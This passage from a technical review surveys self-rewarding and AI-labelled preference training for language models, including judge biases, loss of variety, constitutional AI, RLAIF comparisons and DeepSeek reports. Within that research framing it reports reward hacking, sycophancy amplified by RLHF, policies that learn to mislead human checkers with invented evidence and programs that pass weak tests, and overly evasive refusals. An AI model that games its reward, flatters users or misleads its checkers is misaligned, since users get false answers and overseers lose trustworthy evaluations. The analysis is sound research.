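Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the current model with the one from the previous round. They avoid prompted scores, because training on them made their models of about 7 billion parameters worse from the first round. Instead, they use the reward implied by DPO,

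$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x),$$

which measures how much more likely training has made a response. Both models rank five responses to each prompt, and $C$ is the share of pairs that they put in the same order. If they agree on eight of the ten possible pairs, $C = 0.8$. The new loss is

$$C \cdot L(y_w, y_l) + (1-C) \cdot L(y_l, y_w),$$

where $L(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss with $y_w$ as the preferred response. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the policy separates the two responses further. The new loss reaches its minimum when the policy's implied probability of preferring $y_w$ equals $C$, here 80%, so training has no reason to go beyond that.

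The algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts and applies the average to every pair in the round. It therefore makes training more cautious overall, without singling out the doubtful pairs it was introduced to handle.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on four multiple-choice benchmarks and GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-reward | 80.2 | 49.4 |
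| Two rounds of plain self-rewarding | 80.7 | 40.1 |
| Two rounds with the consistency rule | 83.4 | 50.5 |
| Two rounds with an external reward model and true labels | 82.1 | 59.4 |

Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama-2's score by nine points. The consistency rule prevented this loss but added only one point, while the external reward added ten. A cautious training rule can limit the harm from a poor judge, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. Successive models can also make the same mistakes. With Llama-3, agreement between rounds rose to 92%, although the rankings were at most about 70% accurate.

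*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares a model's prompted verdict on a pair of responses with the verdict implied by its DPO reward. After ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two verdicts disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. The new method penalises differences between the two verdicts' probabilities. It also penalises uncertainty, because otherwise both probabilities could settle at 50%. It applies DPO only to pairs on which the two verdicts agree.

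Over three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. It reached 15.9% with an external reward model and ended at 10.7% with plain self-rewarding. On labelled comparisons, the verdicts were more accurate when the two judges agreed.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to plain self-rewarding, which scored responses one at a time, whereas the new method compared them directly, averaged over four prompts and corrected for length. Without the agreement filter in the third round, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.4%, so other parts of the method account for more than half of that round's gain.

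Liang, Liu and colleagues use consistency to train the judge itself without human labels in *ConsistRM*. They warn that self-training of judges is often unstable and prone to reward hacking.

### Scoring mathematics one step at a time

Yuan and colleagues' method improved most kinds of response but not mathematics or logical reasoning. One wrong line can invalidate a whole solution, which makes a single overall score unreliable. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

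They therefore had the policy judge individual steps. At each point, it writes six possible next steps and compares them with one another. The step that wins the most comparisons is added to the solution, and the best and worst steps become a DPO pair. If all six tie, the search goes back one step.

After three rounds of training in which the model judged its own solutions step by step, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-72B on six mathematics tests rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. A similar starting model that scored whole solutions instead fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The 7B version gained 4.4 points with step-by-step judging and 1.2 points without it.

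The averages exaggerate the difference because they weight two small competition tests the same as much larger ones. For the 72B model, about four fifths of the gain comes from three more correct answers out of 30 on AIME and five more out of 40 on AMC. Accuracy rose by only about one point on both GSM8K and MATH.

This judge also relied heavily on outside help. Zhang and colleagues trained it on examples selected with PRM800K, a set of human labels for individual steps, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations. These examples raised the 72B judge's accuracy from 73.4% to 95.6%. Its accuracy was still 95.6% after three rounds of self-reward, so the judge neither lost skill nor improved while the policy trained.

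### How a judge's bias becomes a habit

Researchers usually measure bias by giving a judge a fixed set of responses. A model's own responses may be better than the others, so counting how often it prefers them would be misleading. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 judges, therefore measures how much more a judge favours a related model's responses than people do. It then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. The remainder was positive for most combinations of judge and criterion.

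A judge's bias towards its own work can't directly favour one of two responses by the same policy, but its preferences about style can. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one stylistic feature of a response at a time and found that preference models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) links the two biases by testing whether changes to response style and post-training data reduce a model's preference for its own work.

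Such tests measure what a judge favours, but training can reinforce only what the policy writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined 174,760 responses from a base policy and found only 19 that fitted any of 14 known types of reward hacking. Even if a judge accepted all 14 types, the policy would rarely have the chance to learn them.

Almost any four responses differ in length, so a judge that slightly favours longer ones pushes the model towards length on nearly every prompt. This is probably why growing length is the best-documented effect of self-scoring in actual training. With step-by-step judging, the 72B model's solutions on MATH went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became about 60% longer, so total length hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the judge's preferences contributed to the shift towards fewer, longer steps.

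*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied a judge's weaknesses during training and found that a tendency in the judge can become a fixed rule in the trained model. Where several judges shared a doubt, the trained model refused to answer, and a jury of judges didn't prevent this. The study covered language-model judges in general, not specifically models that judge themselves, but a self-judge has no obvious protection against the same effect.

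The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how a judge's small preference can greatly change what a model writes. Suppose 5% of a model's short stories are set in a lighthouse, and the judge gives these 4.5 points and all others 4. With the score as the reward and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a lighthouse story by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises their share from 5% to 89%.

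### Less variety

Each of those lighthouse stories might be slightly better than the story it replaced, and a reader who saw only one would have no complaint. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scores for individual responses can't reveal a loss of variety, because the remaining responses do score well. Researchers have to compare many responses to the same prompt to detect the loss, and most training runs don't include such a check.

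Ordinary RLHF, without self-scoring, can also make responses less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work that found this in summaries, both of the same text and across different texts. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes this loss of variety to the training objective itself. A larger $\beta$ preserves variety but also keeps the policy closer to a base model that people like less. Raising the sampling temperature afterwards doesn't restore the variety lost in training, according to research reviewed in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

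Each further round makes the problem worse because it trains on responses from an already narrower policy. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) reviews proofs that repeatedly retraining a model on its own highest-reward outputs reduces the outputs' variance until it collapses, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards to prevent this. *DIVE* (2025) samples more responses per question, reuses responses from all earlier rounds and chooses pairs that are varied as well as good.

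A model judging its own responses could in theory assess a batch of them for variety, but the methods described here score responses one at a time or in pairs. Their scores therefore don't measure the loss of variety, and neither does the usual evaluation.

### Facts and safety

Over Yuan and colleagues' two rounds, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 69%, but its score on Natural Questions, which asks for short factual answers, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. The model may have become worse at recalling facts, or its answers may just have matched the expected wording less often.

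Neither test counts false statements in long responses, where a self-judge seems most likely to miss them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* cites evidence that judges struggle to recognise a correct answer when they couldn't have answered the question themselves. A self-judge is always in that position when the policy makes something up because it doesn't know the answer.

Yuan and colleagues didn't evaluate safety, but they suggested that a judge that improves over time might catch problems that earlier versions missed. A related experiment gives some reason to doubt this. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own outputs, using harmless messages from a simulated reader. In one version, the safety training eroded even though the model initially refused every unsafe request and the reader praised whatever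 it wrote, including refusals.

That model didn't score its own responses, so the result doesn't measure the effect of self-reward. But it shows that repeated self-training can unintentionally remove a model's refusals. A team that trains only on helpfulness scores should therefore test refusals after each round.

### When another model grades the result

The win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard come from GPT-4 models. Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the standard for whether their judge had improved. If the self-judge and GPT-4 share a preference that people don't have, training on the self-judge's scores will raise the scores GPT-4 gives.

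Suppose a model uses bullet points in half its responses and people don't care either way, but the self-judge and the benchmark's grader both prefer bullet points to plain text in 70% of otherwise equal comparisons. Against a reference model that always writes plain text, the model's win rate starts at 60%, the average of 70% for its bulleted responses and 50% for its plain ones. Once training has taught the model to use bullet points every time, its win rate is 70%, even though its answers are no better for users.

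Controlling for length removes one such preference but leaves those for bullet points, flattery and a confident tone. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that using different models for training and grading may not be enough.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) shows a good way to check whether a model has merely learned to score well on the classifier that rewards it. The reward came from a separate safety classifier. When the researchers repeated the training with a classifier from another family, 8 of 11 measures from the original classifier still improved. They also tested the model with judges that had no part in the training and on benchmarks with predefined labels.

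Judges from different model families can still share a preference. Zhou found that three such judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. Labelled benchmarks avoid this problem, so the results of *CREAM* are easier to trust than a win rate. However, these benchmarks test multiple-choice questions and arithmetic, and provide little evidence about whether a letter is well written.

The most direct check for open-ended writing is to have people compare responses without knowing their source. Fifty prompts are too few, because a 60–40 split could easily be chance. The evaluators should be independent of the research team and see some pairs of similar length.

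### Whether a prompted score sharpens the policy

The sharpening theorems use log-probability as the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* calls this reward "LLM-as-a-Judge", a term that usually means prompting a model for a verdict, but the paper's guarantees don't cover a model that writes a score out of five.

Training on the log-probability of the whole response produced very short responses, whereas training on Yuan and colleagues' prompted scores made responses more than twice as long. A theory in which training moves the model towards the base model's most probable response would have wrongly predicted shorter responses from the prompted scores.

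Part of the theory still applies. When the reward is a frozen judge's score, training still concentrates probability on fewer responses, but on the ones with the highest scores. Training also still depends on coverage, because with four samples per prompt, a type of response with a probability of 1% appears for only about 4% of prompts, however highly the judge would rate it. This fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation of their results, which is that they think the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew.

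Scoring out of five also produces many ties. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy converges to the base model restricted to the top-scoring responses, which keep their relative probabilities. If every response gets a 5, the reward has no effect. This may explain why Yuan and colleagues gained nothing when they fine-tuned on 11,254 responses with perfect scores, although DPO on pairs worked. It also explains why the rising scores under the meta-judge were a problem.

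The theory predicts even less when the judge is updated, because a new prompted judge can reverse the order of the responses in any round, while repeated training on log-probability never changes it. The disagreement between prompted verdicts and DPO rewards in Mistral-7B doesn't show how often this reversal happens, because the DPO reward measures the change in a response's probability since the start of training, not the probability itself. Researchers could find out with little extra work by recording each response's log-probability next to its score and counting, in every round, how often the two rank a pair in the same order.

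## Direct comparisons with training on human preferences

The most direct way to compare human labels with a model's is to train two copies of the same model, one on each kind of label, and ask people which copy's responses they prefer. This is expensive because it requires paying for the human labels that self-judgement is supposed to replace. In the largest comparisons, the judge and the policy were different models, so the results only partly apply to self-judgement.

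### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large test in 2022. They replaced human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. They trained their final reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, so people still supplied over 40% of the labels.

Before any reinforcement learning, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. Without this step, reinforcement learning would have had few harmless responses to favour, because the helpful assistant rarely refused.

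The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each prompt, and a pretrained language model from the same series, without that fine-tuning, chose the less harmful one. In a second version, the helpful assistant was the judge and reasoned before it chose. The probabilities it assigned were close to 0% or 100%, and training on them made the policy's responses more extreme, so the team limited every label to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 between the two responses, and a 60% label to a gap of only 0.4.

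Crowdworkers compared 24 saved versions of the resulting models in conversation, making 8,135 choices about harmlessness and 10,274 about helpfulness. They judged the models trained on AI labels more harmless than the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained on AI labels were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness.

However, the crowdworkers in this test had different instructions from those who had made the human labels. The earlier workers chose the more harmless response, which was often an evasive one such as "I can't answer that". The new workers were told to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels had learned to be evasive, and its harmlessness rating fell late in training. It kept improving on a separate score, which predicted how far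 an attacker had succeeded in getting harmful text out of the model.

The models also differed before reinforcement learning began, as one had already been trained on the rewritten answers and the other was a plain pretrained model. The result is good evidence that training on written principles can produce a harmless assistant, but weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do.

With too much training on the AI labels, the policy became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers.

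### The same comparison on three tasks

Lee and colleagues directly compared human labels with a language model's, which they pointed out Bai and colleagues hadn't done. In the main runs, the policy was PaLM 2 XS and the labeller was the much larger PaLM 2 L. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they took an existing set of human comparisons (92,000 for the summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of dialogue), trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels, and then trained a policy against each.

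Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of responses. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the responses from best to worst without ties. For harmless dialogue, they marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe. The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
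|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against the baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The figures are the share of comparisons won by the first model named. On summaries, both trained policies wrote about 160 characters and the baseline wrote 132. Adjusting for length removes about half of the trained policies' advantage over the baseline there, but barely affects the comparison between the two kinds of label.

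In harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% for the baseline. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' result but isn't fully independent of it, because both studies used human labels from Anthropic's earlier data collection. If those labels were unusually poor, that would explain why AI labels did better in both studies.

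A 50% win rate also doesn't prove that the two kinds of label are equally good. With 500 independent comparisons, for example, the margin of error would be more than four percentage points either way. The summaries may have been too easy a test, since raters preferred both trained policies' summaries to the dataset's human-written ones about 80% of the time. On a fourth dataset, of general human preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement once the team adjusted for length.

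Agreement with human labels, the usual test of a judge, is an unreliable guide to how well a policy will turn out. Reward models trained on human labels predicted new human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels (79% against 74% for summaries, 76% against 68% for helpful dialogue and 72% against 70% for harmless dialogue), but they didn't produce better policies. In another test, the team trained two policies on AI labels from different prompts. People preferred the summaries from one policy by 59% to 41%, although its reward model agreed with people less often (74% of the time, against 78%).

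### Judges no larger than the policy

Two further experiments come closer to self-judgement. In one, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS labelled the summaries instead of PaLM 2 L, and the trained policy beat the baseline 68% of the time, or 59% after adjusting for length. With PaLM 2 L as the labeller, the figures were 71% and 59%. The difference is surprisingly small, given that the smaller labeller agreed with people on only 63% of pairs and the larger one on 78%. Even rough labels may have been enough to improve on this baseline.

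In the second experiment, the small model scored each response from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. The resulting policy beat the baseline on summaries 74% of the time (65% adjusted for length), and it won 60% of the time against the policy trained on the same small model's comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring avoids two problems: a reward model copies the judge imperfectly, and it is trained on the starting policy's responses, which become less and less like the policy's own as training continues.

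On helpful dialogue, the scoring model was the same checkpoint the policy started from. The policy trained on its scores beat that checkpoint 66% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels beat it 64% of the time. This is the study's best result for self-judgement in the strict sense. The comparison is indirect, because the study reports no head-to-head result between the two trained policies. The judge was also frozen, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over repeated rounds with a judge that changes.

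### Labels that fit together

A prompted judge normally considers each pair of responses separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a whole dataset at once and look for the set of labels that makes most sense together. They call the method internal coherence maximization. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

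$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label after seeing all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as preferring A to B and also B to A, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$.

Suppose the task is to decide which of two actions is more harmless, and the pairs are honesty against lying and correct code against code that cheats its tests. Choosing honesty and correct code is consistent, and so is choosing lying and cheating, but the model assigns a higher probability to the first set of labels because it has learned from ordinary text what "harmless" means. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can also end up giving everything the same label, since such labels are very easy to predict. This happened almost every time when the team removed the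 penalty on a task that involved comparing responses.

Trying every possible set of labels is impractical, so the search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. It can return to earlier examples, so a bad start usually does little harm.

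The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the finished labels and measured their accuracy as judges, in per cent:

| Source of the training labels | Is this arithmetic solution correct? | Is this claim true? | Which response is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| One person per pair | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Coherence search | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

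The test labels in the last column are the majority choices of four people. On these, a model trained on its own labels predicted the majority better than one trained on individual people's labels. The pretrained models scored close to chance on all three tasks when asked directly for a verdict, so the search apparently brought out knowledge that a plain prompt didn't.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models and people could tell which of two blog posts a man had written, a task on which models do better. The five people they hired were right 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time, whether it was trained on coherent labels or true ones. Training it on labels from people who do the task poorly would have made it less accurate.

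One control bears on the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy and AI labels biased. The team made labels exactly as accurate as the model's own but with errors scattered at random, and these worked worse. This seems to contradict the argument that random errors do less damage than consistent ones, but the team put the labelled examples in the model's prompt, which had room for at most 160 on one of the tasks, so the random errors had little chance to average out. The team also didn't train a policy against the labels, so no policy could learn to exploit their consistent errors.

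### An assistant trained without new preference labels

Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of the method to train an assistant. A pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The team trained one reward model on these labels and a second on human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet over 250,000 episodes. Because Claude's labels came from the assistant's own pretrained model, training on them is close to self-judgement with a frozen judge.

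The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. It also learned faster, by a factor of 2.5 on chat.

However, the assistants' responses were scored by the reward model that Anthropic uses for the larger Claude 4 Opus, not compared by people. Its bias towards Anthropic's models can't have decided the outcome, since both assistants were Claude models. But it may favour the same kinds of responses as the pretrained model that labelled the pairs, in which case it would score the assistant trained on those labels too highly.

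The team tested the reward models directly on comparisons with known answers. With 5,000 pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on the model's own labels. The difference was clearest on two hard sets, where the reward model trained on human labels reached 66% and most of the others did little better than guessing. With only 512 human labels, it was 6% worse than the reward model trained on 5,000 of the model's own labels. For the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's own labels gave slightly better results than 5,000 human labels.

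Five thousand pairs is a small dataset for RLHF. InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts. The experiment therefore shows that a strong pretrained model can replace a modest number of good human labels with some loss of accuracy, but not that the two would still perform equally well with ten times as many human labels.

### What the model cannot guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs in which only the better poem mentioned the sun. The model could not infer this preference, so its labels for which poem was better were no more accurate than guesses.

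A person could have conveyed the preference with a few dozen labels. Human labels mainly add information that isn't in the model. In the earlier three-response example, a reward for log-probability could never raise the second response above the first, but a human reward easily did. The sun example is artificial, but much of what developers want from an assistant is similar. A company may want its support assistant never to promise a delivery date, and pretraining doesn't teach a model that such a promise makes an answer worse.

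Developers can often put such a preference into the prompt instead of collecting labels. Here, "Prefer the poem that mentions the sun" would have been enough. Labels are more useful for preferences that people can recognise but can't easily describe. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

### How raters' taste for agreement grows in training

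Human labels also bring people's biases into training, including a preference for answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how optimisation affects this preference.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model endorses it with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree with the user, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the mistake. The exact solution of the RLHF objective then changes the probability of agreeing by

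$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. If the base model nearly always corrects the user, the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and agreement increases little.

A mild bias in the raters can have a large effect on the trained model. If people choose the agreeable response over the correct one 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is about 0.5. A model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time before training would then do so 64% of the time after training with $\beta = 0.25$, and 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

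The average win rate of agreeable responses doesn't determine whether training increases agreement. The reward depends on log-odds, so a strong preference on a few pairs can outweigh a weak one on many. Suppose raters choose the agreeable response 60% of the time on nine tenths of the pairs, but choose the correction 99% of the time on the rest. Agreeable responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average reward is slightly higher for corrections, so light training would reduce agreement.

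Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards that publicly available reward models give for agreeing with a user's mistake and for correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples made the chosen response more likely to agree with the mistake on questions where agreeing had the higher average reward, and more likely to correct it on the rest.

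This confirms the second half of the argument, that a biased reward produces a biased policy. The evidence for the first half is less direct, because the team tested reward models rather than the people whose choices trained them. They cite earlier research in which raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness.

Shapira and colleagues regard their analysis as support for feedback that doesn't come from people. That may be too hopeful, because the formula doesn't depend on who supplied the labels, and a self-judge that rewards agreement would produce the same drift. The remedy they derive subtracts $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief, whenever this quantity is positive. This requires detecting such responses during training, perhaps with a language model, and the policy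 might then learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people

A more serious worry is that a policy trained on human approval may learn to make its errors convincing. Zhou's experiment found a similar effect with a self-judge, which accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for the effect in human judges, using 250 questions about long stories and 250 programming problems. The judges had three minutes to check an answer about a story and ten to check a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

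| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of general human preferences | 9.4 points | 47% → 70% |
| Stories, model of human verdicts on such answers | 6.0 points | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 30% → 48% |

Training barely increased the share of correct answers. The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers about the stories and wrote tangled programs that passed the checkers' own tests. The checkers spent at least as much time on these answers as before, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

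Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. The training program cut every story off at about 480 tokens, although the stories averaged 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models were not given any of the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

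They then repeated only the experiment with the model of general preferences. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model that could process that much text, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain.

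Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the study in which people checked the answers, so their critique shows that training can improve accuracy but not that people would have caught the remaining errors. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, although they found that it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original team told them that limited information was a deliberate part of the design.

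The evidence still supports the narrower result that when a reward can't depend on correctness, training makes wrong answers more persuasive to both people and models. The programming experiment also fits this description, since its reward came from two easy tests that stood in for a human checker. When the 2024 team used correctness itself as the reward, the remaining errors misled people far less often. These results don't establish how often ordinary RLHF, with well-informed raters, teaches a model to mislead. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead exists, and say it has already caused trouble in released products trained on users' reactions.

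The choice between human and AI labels should depend mainly on what the judge can see and check. A hurried person and a model have the same weakness when neither has the story, so replacing one with the other doesn't remove it.

### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Since people and models tend to make different mistakes, using both kinds of label might work better than using either alone. Lee and colleagues tried the simplest way of combining them for summarization, training one reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When raters compared the two policies directly, they liked them equally.

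Pooling human and model labels has an obvious weakness, because the cheaper model labels soon outnumber the human ones. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two answers. A model labels 100,000 pairs and chooses the shorter answer in 40% of them. Another 1,000 pairs are labelled by both people and the model, and people choose the shorter answer in 55% of these and the model in 41%. Pooling the large set with the 1,000 human labels gives 40.1%, which almost entirely reflects the model's labels. It is better to use the 1,000 pairs to measure the model's bias, here 14 points, and add it to the 40%, which gives 54%, close to the human rate.

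According to Liu and colleagues, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to preference training by combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data, and prove conditions under which the combination recovers people's actual preferences. This is harder than in the example because a judge's bias varies with the type of task. A judge may favour longer essays but shorter code, so the human labels have to cover enough cases to reveal both biases.

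Such a correction removes bias from cheap AI labels, but it can't make a handful of human labels as informative as a hundred thousand. Suppose people choose each option half the time, and the model agrees with them on 78% of pairs, as PaLM 2 L did. If AI labels are unlimited and the developer gives them the best possible weight, 1,000 human labels estimate an average about as precisely as 1,460 would on their own. With 95% agreement, they would be worth about 5,300, but people don't agree with one another that often. If two people make the same choice on 75% of pairs, even a model that predicted exactly what share of people would choose each response would make 1,000 human labels worth at most 2,000.

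The correction for the judge's bias may also go out of date. The human labels measure that bias on responses from the starting policy, but training then moves the policy towards responses that the corrected reward still scores too highly. A developer would have to collect some of the human labels again as the policy changes.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for combining human labels with the model's own judgement in a different way. When there are only a few human labels, a language model can fit them all and still generalise badly, because many rules are consistent with them. The paper proposes favouring the rule that is most coherent according to the pretrained model. If someone labels twenty pairs of poems, and the preferred poem in each pair mentions the sun, then "prefers poems about the sun" and "prefers these twenty poems" both fit. The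 first rule should be far more coherent according to the pretrained model. The model's own judgement therefore determines how far to extend the preferences shown in the human labels.

### The labeller has already learned from people

None of these experiments compares training with human judgement to training without it, because every model that supplied labels had already learned from people. GPT-4o had extensive training on human preferences before it labelled data for Wen and colleagues. Lee and colleagues' PaLM 2 models had instruction tuning, though no reinforcement learning, and the team chose the labelling prompts whose results best matched human labels. Bai and colleagues gave their judge model examples written by hand. Even the pretrained Claude and Llama models had learned from human-written text.

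The studies therefore measure what new human labels add for a model that has already learned from many human judgements. This makes the close results less surprising, because if the labeller has learned what people like, its labels should teach a policy much the same things as human labels, including some of the same mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' comparison of responses, accuracy was 65.2% after training on GPT-4o's labels, 65.5% with human labels and 68.0% with the pretrained model's own labels. They suspect that the human data used to train commercial models limits how well those models can judge. This is only one task, and the similar accuracy from GPT-4o's and human labels could be a coincidence.

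It also affects the comparison of costs, because the low price of a GPT-4 label doesn't include the human work that made GPT-4 a good judge. Developers who already have such a model can ignore that work, but it matters a great deal to the question of whether models could do without human preference labels altogether.

A cleaner experiment would use pretrained, instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained versions of one model as labellers. Each would label the same pairs, using prompts fixed without consulting any human labels, and each set of labels would train a fresh copy of the same policy. People would then compare these policies with one trained on new human labels. If the policies got steadily worse as the labeller's own training on human judgements decreased, then much of the value of the AI labels would still come indirectly from human labels.

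## What developers report about self-judgement in released models

Most controlled experiments on self-judgement use models of 72 billion parameters or fewer. Some companies' technical reports describe using it to train much larger models that anyone can download. The clearest accounts come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

### One network as policy and judge in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, and the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that rules or test cases can supply the reward where answers are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the separate reward model of ordinary RLHF with the policy itself, which scores responses using a rubric.

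DeepSeek says that the model it is training also acts as the judge. This is self-judgement in the strict sense, because the judge and the model share weights that change during training. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, a judge of this kind came to approve almost everything when it wasn't also trained to judge. DeepSeek does train its model to judge, using reinforcement learning for both judging and answering. It says that this needs only a "minimal set" of human annotations, but doesn't say how many. It also calls the scoring "highly robust" without giving an error rate.

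The self-judging took place one step before the released model. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists, for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single student to imitate them. The student writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

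where the weights $w_i$ reflect each specialist's importance. No judge scores anything at this stage. But if only one specialist is relevant to a prompt, the loss is zero only when the student matches it exactly. If a specialist had learned to write long answers because it scored them highly, the student would learn that too.

V4 also judged its own work in one of the mathematics tests. It wrote informal solutions, discarded those that failed its own check, and used the rest to guide formal proofs in the language Lean. A separate program made the final check of each proof, so a mistake in V4's own check could waste computation or lose a good idea, but it couldn't make a false proof count as correct.

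### DeepSeek-V3's votes

DeepSeek had already used self-judgement in V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company followed the constitutional AI approach and used V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. It also tested V3's judgement on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
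|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, one verdict | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, majority of six | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
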